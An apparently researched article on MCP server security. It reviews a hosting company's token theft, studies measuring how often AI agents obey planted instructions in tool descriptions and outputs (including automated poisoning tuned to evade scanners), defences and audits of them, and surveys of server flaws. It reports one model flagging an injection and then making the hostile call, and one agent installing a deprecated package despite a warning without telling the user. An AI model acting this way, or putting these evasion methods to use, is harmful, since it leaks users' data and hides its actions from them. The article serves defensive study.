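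The attacker is known to have compromised 56 projects. *Mittwald gehackt*, an article by the Swiss web host Cyberdine Systems, reports that some projects contained traces of the attacker retrieving files, databases or mailboxes. Cyberdine competes with Mittwald, but its account is consistent with Mittwald's decision to tell affected customers individually whether this had happened to them. Mittwald has found no sign that anyone published the data.

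Mittwald cancelled all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. But an attacker who had already used a token to get into a project could have added an SSH key or copied the password for an outside service, and either would still work after the token was cancelled. Mittwald therefore told everyone who had used the server after 27 October to assume that their account was compromised, look for SSH users they had not created, and replace any credentials stored in their projects.

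In Mittwald's account, the attacker exploited a flaw in a program on the internet and did not deceive a model. Customers' assistants did not need to be running at the time. David describes the lesson as older than AI, which is fair, since a badly written web page could leak session tokens too. But an MCP server that acts for many customers is a valuable target, as Smithery was, because it has to handle credentials for all of them.

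Cornelißen recommends that customers of other companies check whether they can limit an assistant's token to individual projects or to read-only access. At Mittwald, such a limit would have reduced what each stolen token gave access to, if the server held only the restricted token.

### What Mittwald has not explained

Mittwald has not said what the flaw was. It could have been in the company's own code, which would affect only its customers, or in an open-source MCP library, which could also put other companies at risk. Mittwald promised a detailed report for the week beginning 9 November, but according to Cornelißen it had not appeared by 13 November.

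By then Mittwald had suffered a second attack, which exploited a flaw in its website on the night before 12 November. Mittwald took the site offline and again shut down its customer centre, mStudio and all SSH access. It said that nobody had taken over or defaced the site and that it had found no sign that the attackers had reached internal systems. Customers' websites and mailboxes kept running. By the afternoon of 13 November everything was back except the MCP server, and Mittwald referred customers to its command-line tool as a replacement.

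This second attack did not go through MCP, which Mittwald had turned off eight days earlier. Cornelißen writes that the same attackers had returned. The timing makes this plausible, but the published details do not establish it. News of the first attack could also have drawn others to look for weaknesses.

Meyer believes that the October attacker used AI tools because the company's logs show only seconds between some steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script can work that fast too. Martin asked Mittwald how it had told AI tools from a script and received no immediate answer, and Cornelißen reports that the company could not clearly distinguish them. A person with a few scripts could also have carried out the week of disguised preparation. The theft of tokens through an MCP server is well established, but the claim that AI carried it out rests on Mittwald's interpretation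 of its logs.

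## Controlled tests of how often agents obey planted instructions

The WhatsApp, GitHub and Sentry demonstrations relied on deceiving a model, unlike most known attacks on real users. Since August 2025, several research groups have tested many models to measure how often such deception works. In the largest test, attacks succeeded between 0.4% and 49.7% of the time, depending mainly on the model.

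### Twelve setups and eighteen models

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that passes messages between the model and the MCP servers. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, by Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace, examines whether the framework protects against planted instructions. They tested eleven popular frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, as well as a direct connection to the model with no framework.

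The researchers tested these twelve setups with 18 models and 45 attacks, in 9,720 trials. Twenty-six of the attacks used the tool description, and the other 19 used routes such as tool outputs. In each trial, the agent had access to a genuine server that could handle files and send web requests, and a hostile server with a poisoned tool. A shared folder contained a planted secret. The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary request.

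An attack counted as successful if the agent made a tool call containing the attacker's web address or the secret, if it read a planted file, or if the attacker's web server received a request. By this measure, 2,113 attacks succeeded, or 22.9% of the trials that produced a usable result. These successes varied in seriousness:

| What the researchers confirmed | Trials |
|---|---|
| The attacker's web server received the secret | 255 |
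| The web server received a request without the secret | 487 |
| The agent made a hostile tool call, but nothing reached the web server | 1,371 |

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in fewer than 3% of usable trials. That figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 trials in the last group the agent called a tool on the hostile server. The server recorded the call and forwarded nothing, but a real attacker running it would already have had whatever the call contained.

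Nine of the twelve setups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none checked tool descriptions. The other three differed for accidental reasons. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the attacks. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that models proposed. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%, probably because it presents tools to the model as Python code.

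The averages hide some effects of the framework on individual models. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar setups, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured in one framework will hold in another. Still, the differences between models were much larger overall:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
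| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted planted instructions far better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Sonnet 5 was less consistent. In four of its ten failures, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the hostile call anyway. A host that relied on the model's warnings would still have lost the data in those cases.

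Success rates also varied by type of attack. Attacks that relied on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 trials. This is mildly reassuring about hidden text in tool descriptions, though Claude Code did obey invisible characters in a file in the Slack demonstration. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance rule worked 66% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute this to weaker safety training in languages other than English, but the false compliance rule could also explain it.

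The researchers sent five reports of these problems to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain said its library is expected to pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft said the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and the maintainers of an MCP development kit said that protection against rug pulls comes from the host's review of tool calls. Each reply is defensible alone, but together they leave nobody responsible for checking descriptions.

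### From MCPTox to newer models

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers added poisoned tools to 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total. They wrote the attacks with help from language models and checked each one by hand. They report 1,348 cases, although their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

They tested 20 model settings and counted a success when the model proposed calling a genuine tool in a way that would do what the attacker wanted. This is a looser standard than Shaikh and Montaruli's, because the call did not have to run. Success rates averaged 36.5% and ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

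The most effective attacks changed a value in a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. The WhatsApp demonstrations used the same method. Attacks that tried to make the model perform an unrelated call succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on what triggered them. This is probably because an agent that sends an email to the wrong address is still mostly doing what the user asked.

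Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which they attribute to better instruction-following. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The effect of size was less clear, since the larger Qwen3-14b had a lower rate than Qwen3-8b with reasoning on.

The 2026 results strongly suggest that more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were among the most resistant. Refusals also became much more common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate in MCPTox, at under 3%, and a year later Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in about 42% of its trials. The most likely reason is training against these attacks. However, Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques, so some models may have learned to recognise those techniques without becoming equally resistant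 to new ones.

Rates from different tests are a poor guide to progress. A model that can't use a tool properly will look safe in a test that counts only hostile calls. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in the 2026 test, where it may have made few tool calls of any kind. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model could complete the user's task without an attack. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 failed with two servers because of compatibility problems with tool calls.

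### Instructions in tools that the agent never calls

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it, as the fact-of-the-day attack showed. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such tools. One language model rewrote the poisoned description, another tested it on sample requests, and a third judged whether it looked malicious. The first model then used this feedback to improve the description, for up to three rounds.

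The researchers compared the results with hand-written attacks from 548 MCPTox cases, using 12 model settings:

| Model | Hand-written attacks | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8b, reasoning off | 4.3% | 7.4% |

Automation raised the rate by more than ten percentage points in eight of the 12 settings, but made little difference in others. The most widely quoted result, 84.2%, is the least certain. Li and colleagues measured a rate of 48.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo against the hand-written attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues reported only 1.2% for the same type of attack in their basic setting. The two papers roughly agree on most other models. A change in the model or the setup could explain the gap. Li and colleagues also ran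 each setting only once.

The automated descriptions were also much harder to detect. The researchers tested them with AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. Its developers, Yang, Zheng and colleagues, explain in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that it uses a language model to audit MCP servers because fixed rules can't capture flaws that depend on meaning. With o1-mini as its model, the scanner flagged 17.2% of the hand-written tools but only 1.0% of the automated ones. A stricter detection method flagged 77.4% of the hand-written tools and 31.4% of the automated ones.

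These figures suggest that a scanner's success against known attacks is a poor guide to its success against an attacker who can test descriptions on a similar scanner before publishing them. But stronger models detected more of the tools, so the attacker's advantage may not last.

### Whether descriptions or outputs are more dangerous

Invariant Labs guessed that models follow instructions in tool outputs less readily than those in tool descriptions, because outputs have less authority or are less prominent in the context. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* by putting identical hostile text in either place.

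The tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents do tasks involving banking, Slack, travel and office work. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Planted instructions were placed in either a tool's description or a tool's output, and neither location was consistently more effective across the 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the instructions 74.6% of the time when they were in a description and 8.8% when they were in an output. GPT-4.1 obeyed them 6.8% of the time in a description and 54.9% in an output.

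Moving the text could therefore change which model looked safer, and it changed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models. Most models' rates changed much less than Gemini 3 Flash's. For the median model, a test that used only outputs underestimated the higher of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points.

Invariant Labs' guess may be right about some models, including whichever one Cursor was using, but it is wrong about others. Wang and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that outputs are more prominent because they are the most recent text the model has read. When they put attacks written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, almost none worked on Qwen3-8b. They noted that these attacks did not specify when the model should act, which poisoned descriptions normally do. The wording may have caused the failure, and they did not run the same texts as outputs for comparison.

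How often agents obey a planted instruction also depends on where it appears. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, gave agents long tasks that required reading many kinds of files and messages. GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file. This behaviour is reasonable because programmers put real instructions in README files, but in a public project a stranger may be able to edit them. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent ignored the planted text, and only a few because it recognised and rejected it.

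Planted instructions can work only if the agent's software shows them to the model. An MCP server can send general instructions for its use, separately from its tool descriptions. In *Nothing Breaks* (2026), hostile text in either place succeeded in 40 out of 40 trials on both models tested. However, OpenAI's agent development kit does not show the server's instructions to the model, and attacks placed in them failed in all 40 trials. With the kit modified to include those instructions, the attack worked every time. Most frameworks do nothing comparable to block attacks through tool descriptions.

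Output attacks could harm more users even if they succeed less often, because they don't require a hostile server.

### Why a low success rate can still matter

Even an assistant that resists 99% of hostile messages offers little protection if an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success to steal a password. Suppose an email assistant has a 1% chance of obeying each hostile message, independent of the others, and an attacker sends it 300 messages, each worded differently. The probability that it ignores all of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 messages, the chance is about 63%.

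Real attempts are not fully independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole test, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points and 93.5% of individual trials had the same result. A message that failed once would therefore often fail again if sent unchanged. An attacker would do better to reword it or try more people, both of which take little effort, and MCP-ITP shows that a language model can do much of the rewording.

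An average rate also combines attacks that rarely work with attacks that nearly always do, so it can make a model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker. A model that obeys one attack every time and ignores 99 others has the same 1% rate as the assistant in the example, but an attacker who finds the one that works needs to send it only once.

Repeated attempts give the defender more chances to notice an attack. Three hundred strange emails might attract attention, whereas a poisoned tool that a few hundred people install would reach many agents while sending each only one description.

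### Screening, signing and checking descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that checks descriptions when a server connects. It looks for commands that mention tools or web addresses, for encoded text, and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, six of them because they contained legitimate instructions to use a related tool instead.

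The scanner missed attacks in tool outputs and in descriptions that used another language or presented the theft as company policy. It is worth having because it costs almost nothing to run, but developers would be unwise to rely on it.

Defences designed for one channel may not protect another. Sakib and colleagues tested two common methods: repeating the user's request after each tool output, and marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Both greatly reduced attacks through tool outputs but left much more risk from tool descriptions. A filter that took descriptions into account reduced both kinds of attack.

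*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) takes another approach, comparing what a tool is supposed to do with what its code does. Invariant Labs' adding tool would suit this check, because its description included a demand for private files that the code did not need. A related proposal, TRUSTDESC, would generate the description from the code instead of accepting the author's version. Both methods require access to the code, which users of remote servers rarely have, and neither would help against a hostile message returned by a tool whose description is accurate.

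ETDI, a 2025 proposal, uses signed and versioned tool definitions to protect against rug pulls. A signature can show who published a description and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is harmless, so an attacker who registers as a publisher could sign a poisoned tool from the start.

Some defences do well in tests but interfere with ordinary work. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, review six of them. One, which combined signatures with a second model and simple rules, flagged 21.6% of harmless requests and reduced the share of tasks agents completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. MCPShield, which uses a language model to assess servers at several stages, raised average protection against 76 malicious servers from about 10% to 95%. But it refused between 2% and 29% of requests to harmless servers, depending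 on the model.

MindGuard tracks which parts of the context influence a model's decision. It detected 91.2% of poisoned decisions with 0.9% false alarms, the best balance of the six. However, it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a commercial model's provider has but most companies using the model don't.

Each group tested its defence on different attacks, so developers can't use these numbers to choose between the defences. Even a single paper may be misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that one summary reports up to 94% fewer successful attacks, while the paper's own results show average reductions between 37% and 51%.

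### An audit of a layered defence

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then examined CASCADE, a defence they had built. It combines fixed rules, a comparison with known attacks, and an optional review by a language model. CASCADE allows each text, blocks it or refers it to a person. The researchers ran it on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious, and studied the record of every decision.

The reported accuracy depended heavily on how they counted referrals. Without the language model, the results were:

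| Measure | Referrals count as alarms | Only blocks count as alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts caught | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 11.70% | 1.51% |

A developer could truthfully advertise the high detection rate from one column and the low false alarm rate from the other, but neither column shows that CASCADE referred 68.5% of all texts to a person. Few companies could pay people to review that many texts, and the reviewers would probably develop approval fatigue.

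Turning on the language model changed no results under the first way of counting, but it reduced the share of referrals to 38.6%. It blocked 1,492 texts that would otherwise have gone to a person, all but 49 of them malicious. Each review took about 2.5 seconds.

The test texts also inflated CASCADE's results. The researchers had made about two thirds of them by placing an existing text inside one of five fixed templates. Four templates appeared only with malicious texts and the fifth only with harmless ones. A rule based only on the template caught 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, which was better than CASCADE's stand-alone rule engine with its 93 patterns. On distinct texts without templates, the full system caught 85.8% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21.1% of the harmless ones.

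The audit also showed that published code and test data may not be enough for others to understand a result. The rule engine the researchers had tested separately differed from the one in the full system. The rule for blocking high-scoring texts worked only on the first 48 requests because of a warm-up period that the description omitted. As a result, twelve malicious texts were blocked early in the run but only referred when they appeared again.

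After that, without the language model, every block came from a component meant to check tool outputs. CASCADE was also running this component on the beginning of each input. It reacted to words like "password", so it blocked a question about how to reset a forgotten one. The language model gave different verdicts on identical texts in 23 of 360 groups.

An earlier version of the paper reported the results of the rule engine alone as those of the whole system. The researchers could make these findings about their own work only because they had saved each decision. They recommend that others report how many texts a defence allows, refers and blocks, and publish the individual decisions. Similar audits would probably find errors in other defences, since most researchers have not checked theirs this closely.

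### Where defences are missing

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, looked at 13 existing defences and asked which part of the system each one protects. They listed 49 types of attack and assigned each to the part best placed to stop it. They then estimated how many of those attacks each defence could address:

| Part of the system | Highest coverage by any one defence |
|---|---|
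| Directories and distribution of servers | 100% |
| Servers and the running of tools | 50% |
| Network connections | 50% |
| The model | 44% |
| The host | 38% |
| The MCP client | 36% |

The host has one of the lowest figures, although it is well placed to stop many of the attacks in the earlier demonstrations. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that developers tend to put defences where tools are easiest to inspect instead of where those defences could best prevent harm. They propose that hosts check calls against clear policies, limit permissions and keep auditable records.

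Network connections are less well protected than the table suggests. Ten of the 13 defences cover none of the attacks on them, which include traffic interception and DNS rebinding. The paper's text gives the number as 12, which contradicts its own figures.

These percentages describe what each defence should be able to do, based on its design. The researchers did not run any attacks, and some of their judgements are generous. For example, they credit AIM-MCP with covering the mcp-remote flaw, but AIM-MCP works by giving the agent security warnings and instructions, which could not stop a command that runs during sign-in.

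The high figure for directories is for ToolHive, a system for installing and managing MCP servers, which can protect only the people who use it. The developers who downloaded postmark-mcp from npm or a fake trading server from GitHub did not get their software through ToolHive.

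## Surveys of flaws in deployed servers

Published estimates of how many MCP servers have security problems range from about 1% to 97%. Some studies count only flaws that people reproduced by hand, while others count any server that a scanner flagged. Many of the higher figures come from security companies, which pay for their own research and sell protection against the problems they find.

### 253 flaws on 118 servers

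*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more reliable counts. In October the researchers, from universities in the United States and France, reported 253 verified flaws affecting 343 tools on 118 servers. They used fuzzing, in which a program sends a tool large numbers of hostile inputs and monitors its behaviour. They sent the inputs straight to the tools, so they didn't have to deceive a model.

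The researchers started with 13,875 records from an existing collection of MCP servers and kept those with a GitHub repository, at least ten stars and code in Python or JavaScript. Many of these servers would not start or needed an account with an outside service. The researchers could run tools on only 273.

The program flagged 508 possible flaws. The researchers tried to reproduce each one and read the code, so that they would not count a script-running tool as faulty for running a script. They rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left:

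| Flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output (the tool returns hostile text without neutralising it) | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection (hostile text can forge entries in the server's records) | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

The 118 servers are 43% of those tested, but more than two thirds of the flaws are reflected output or log injection, which usually do less damage than the others. Path traversal affected at most 64 servers, or 23%. During the tests, flaws caused one server to delete files outside its permitted folder and another to close terminal sessions it had not opened.

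The true number of flaws in these servers is higher. When the researchers ran every available check on every tool, they found 13 more. The sample also leaves out most servers that need a login to an outside service, and nobody knows whether those servers are safer.

### Flaws that need more than one tool

ToFu tests each tool separately. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) also looked for flaws that appear only when someone uses several of a server's tools in sequence. In one example, a server had one tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. An attacker could write a dangerous command into a file and then ask the first tool to run the file.

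The researchers, from universities in the United States and Singapore, collected 10,121 servers from GitHub and four public directories. Their scanner used a language model to suggest possible flaws, then applied fixed rules to reject implausible ones. It produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved more than one tool. The researchers then sampled 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language. They tried to reproduce all 150 reports about these servers in a sandbox and succeeded with 124 (83%).

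The researchers warn that their total doesn't measure how common flaws are, so an estimate of about 22,000 flaws in the whole collection would be unreliable. Several reports may describe the same defect. The scanner's accuracy on large servers is also unknown, because servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the multi-tool reports in the full collection but none of those in the sample.

Multi-tool flaws were fairly common in the sample, and the researchers confirmed them on nine of the 100 servers. In a separate case, a widely used browser server could upload a private file to an attacker's website. Its developer called the report out of scope but fixed the problem about two weeks later.

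### From flaws to servers to users

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, studied more than 19,000 open-source MCP servers for the security company Trend Micro. Their estimate shows how easily a number of flaws can turn into a number of servers:

1. An AI agent flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second check reduced these to just over 15,000.
2. The researchers took a random sample of 2,287. Another AI agent kept 438 of them, and people confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample.
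3. The researchers applied this 4.1% to the 19,000 servers and estimated that about 770 of them contain an exploitable flaw.

The third step is a mistake, because 4.1% is the share of flagged flaws that were real, not the share of servers that had one. Applying that rate to the 15,000 flagged flaws gives about 610 real ones. The 93 confirmed flaws were apparently in 68 servers, and at that ratio 610 flaws would be in about 450 servers, or 2.4% of the total. The number of servers could be lower, since a complete check would find more flaws in servers already on the list. It could also be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 candidates that the second agent rejected.

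Neither number shows how many users are at risk. Suppose that 100,000 people each use one of the 19,000 servers, 450 of which have a flaw. If each flawed server has two users, 900 people are at risk, or less than 1%. If one of the 450 instead has 30,000 users, almost a third of all users are at risk, although the number of flawed servers is the same.

The confirmed cases include a server for the 3D graphics program Blender, which had 13,936 recorded events on GitHub, such as code changes. The next most active server had 887. Download counts don't show how many people use a server, and published totals can be inconsistent. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* gives 150 million downloads in its title but 50 million in its findings.

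A user at risk may never be attacked, because an attacker has to know about the flaw and have a way to reach it. Local servers normally accept no connections from the internet, so the attacker would first have to get malicious text to the user's agent. A scan of source code can't show whether anyone has done this.

Trend Micro's team was also stricter than Zha and colleagues about what counts as a flaw. It rejected 56% of the 438 cases because the AI agent had ignored the context. For example, the agent reported that an attacker could change a database through a server that already let its users do so. The stricter standard probably explains part of the difference between the two groups' confirmation rates.

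### Servers that anyone can reach

Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* also counts MCP servers on the public internet. A first scan found 492 servers with neither a login nor encryption, and a scan a few months later found 1,467 exposed servers. Seventy of them offered a tool for running database queries, and at least three could access patient records. Most of the exposed servers still used an outdated connection method.

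The use of AI software was growing quickly, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that developers became more careless. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 164,088 exposed servers running AI software of all kinds in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). Censys notes that exposure alone does not prove that a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it.

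For *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 live public MCP servers and tested 414 of them with harmless requests. Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand and reported 68 flaws, including cases of SQL injection and SSRF. The tests covered only a small part of the total, as Censys had found over 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026.

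Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. But the tests excluded servers that refused connections without a login, so the sample was bound to contain mostly servers that let anyone connect. Some servers without OAuth used keys or simple tokens instead. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials, which is a better measure of open access among servers that answered.

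Three days after that scan, 41.6% of the same servers were unreachable. Padilla sees this as a sign of rushed development without security reviews. It could also mean that many servers were temporarily offline, and it makes any count of public servers uncertain.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, September 2026) found that most reachable remote servers required a login. Sohail tried to connect to all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery at three levels of popularity. Only 76 of the 179 were reachable. Of those, 63 required a login, seven were open and six failed to connect properly.

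Much of this difference comes from Smithery, which handles logins for the servers it hosts. Of the 56 reachable Smithery servers, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 others. Sohail, of the University of Calgary, also found that 65 of the 76 servers used Cloudflare's network, so a failure there could disable most of them at once. The measurements date from June 2025, so the situation may have changed.

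A scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions on the seven open servers, but that is too few to show that poisoning is rare. Sohail points out that a login requirement keeps out security scanners as well as strangers. A company may therefore need an account with a server before it can check the server's tool descriptions.

A server that requires a login may still handle other passwords badly. In a 2025 survey of servers on GitHub, the security company Astrix found that 53% relied on long-lasting keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. Trend Micro found that 48% of more than 19,000 servers came with a recommendation to store passwords and keys in unprotected text files. Invariant Labs' tool for adding numbers stole such a file from Cursor.

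### Percentages that shrink on inspection

The highest estimate comes from a test of security scanners. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers, more than half of which they could run. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but the researchers concluded that these warnings were unreliable. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) contrasts this with the results of his own scanner, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk group.

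In the ToFu study, the number of servers flagged depended heavily on the scanner. The researchers also ran five other tools on their 273 servers. Individual tools flagged between 46 and 119 servers, while 206 servers, or 75%, were flagged by at least one of the six.

*Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Island scanned 33,563 server builds and found a possible concern in 49%. Island did not describe even its higher-priority findings as confirmed flaws. PointGuard AI goes further and declares two thirds of 36,500 servers unsafe for enterprise use. This judgement is based on the company's own A to F grades, which are also part of the product it sells.

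*The State of MCP Security 2026* (Dumbris, 2026) repeats the company PipeLab's claim of an "82% path-traversal vulnerability rate". If ToFu's sample is at all typical, this can't be the share of servers with a confirmed flaw, because path traversal affected at most 23% of the servers in that sample. In the larger collection from which the sample was chosen, only about 60% of Python servers and 50% of JavaScript servers contained the file-opening functions the study looked for. The 82% figure may describe code that could be dangerous, which is much more common than code an attacker can exploit.

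None of these surveys supports another common claim, that 43% of MCP servers are open to command injection. ToFu found flaws on 43% of its servers, but that figure covers every type of flaw. Its three command injection flaws affected at most three servers, or about 1%. Padilla's scanner reported command injection on 38 of 414 servers, or 9%, in a category that also includes attacks on databases. The claim needs a sample and a method that others can check before it is used to describe current servers.

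Such numbers can easily arise when someone reports a share of flaws as a share of servers. For example, remote code execution accounted for 22.5% of the flaws Trend Micro confirmed, but this doesn't mean 22.5% of servers had such a flaw.

### What public directories let in

The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed by OX Security, describes a review of 15,465 public MCP servers. OX took these listings from five directories and found that they led to only 5,095 different hostnames. It did not report testing them for flaws in their code, but looked at where they were hosted:

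| Finding | Share of hostnames |
|---|---|
| Hosted outside the United States | 15.6% |
| Name no longer leads to a server | 2.3% |
| Apparently running on a personal computer | 0.45% |

Six of the abandoned names used expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server, and could send back hostile tool descriptions. Hosting outside the United States, by contrast, is not a flaw, and a European company might prefer it.

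GitHub's registry blocked a test server that OX Security submitted, although most other MCP marketplaces accepted it without a review. OX therefore overgeneralises when it writes that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent of the scanner that Google introduced in 2012 to check Android apps. Even a careful review of published code can't guarantee that a remote server is safe, because its operator can run different code.

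*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) scanned four directories and found vulnerable servers at rates between 1.2% and 4.44%. The study suggests better vetting explains the lowest rate, but it doesn't show that the directory with that rate reviewed its servers more carefully. The scan found suspicious tool descriptions on only 18 servers, and one project the study cites is deliberately vulnerable for teaching. Obvious tool poisoning therefore seems rare in public directories, though a scanner could miss better-disguised text.

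The conditions for attacks through non-malicious servers are much more common. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers and found that 27.2% had at least one tool that could read outside content, access private data or send data out, which are Willison's three conditions. Most of these servers offered tools with only one of these abilities, but a user who connects several servers can give an agent all three.

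### Old servers that agents still install

Coding agents sometimes choose deprecated MCP servers, which their developers no longer maintain. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports on research by Glow Labs, part of a security company. Glow reviewed real coding sessions in which agents had installed or suggested these servers. In one session, a user asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an abandoned example by Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains.

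In 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently taken the old name from its model's training data, and in the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. Glow looked only at sessions that involved a deprecated server, so these figures don't show how often agents make this mistake. The mistake occurred in several coding tools, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Hostile text can make the agent use the server to start another program, which lets an attacker run any command. The user has approved only web browsing, but that approval also allows the attack. Like OpenCode's sign-in flaw, all four have no CVE numbers for security scanners to look up.

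People and automated systems have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Glow has seen no attacks that use these flaws. The maintainers rejected its report because they had archived the browser server in May 2025, and said no fix would come from that repository. They offered to consider marking the package as deprecated on npm, which would produce a warning. That may not help much, because in one session an agent saw such a warning, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

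Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that hosts refuse deprecated servers or warn users about them, including those already installed. Cohen says this works only if every host does it, but a single host could protect its own users. People who keep using the old servers elsewhere would still need a fix from the packages' owners.
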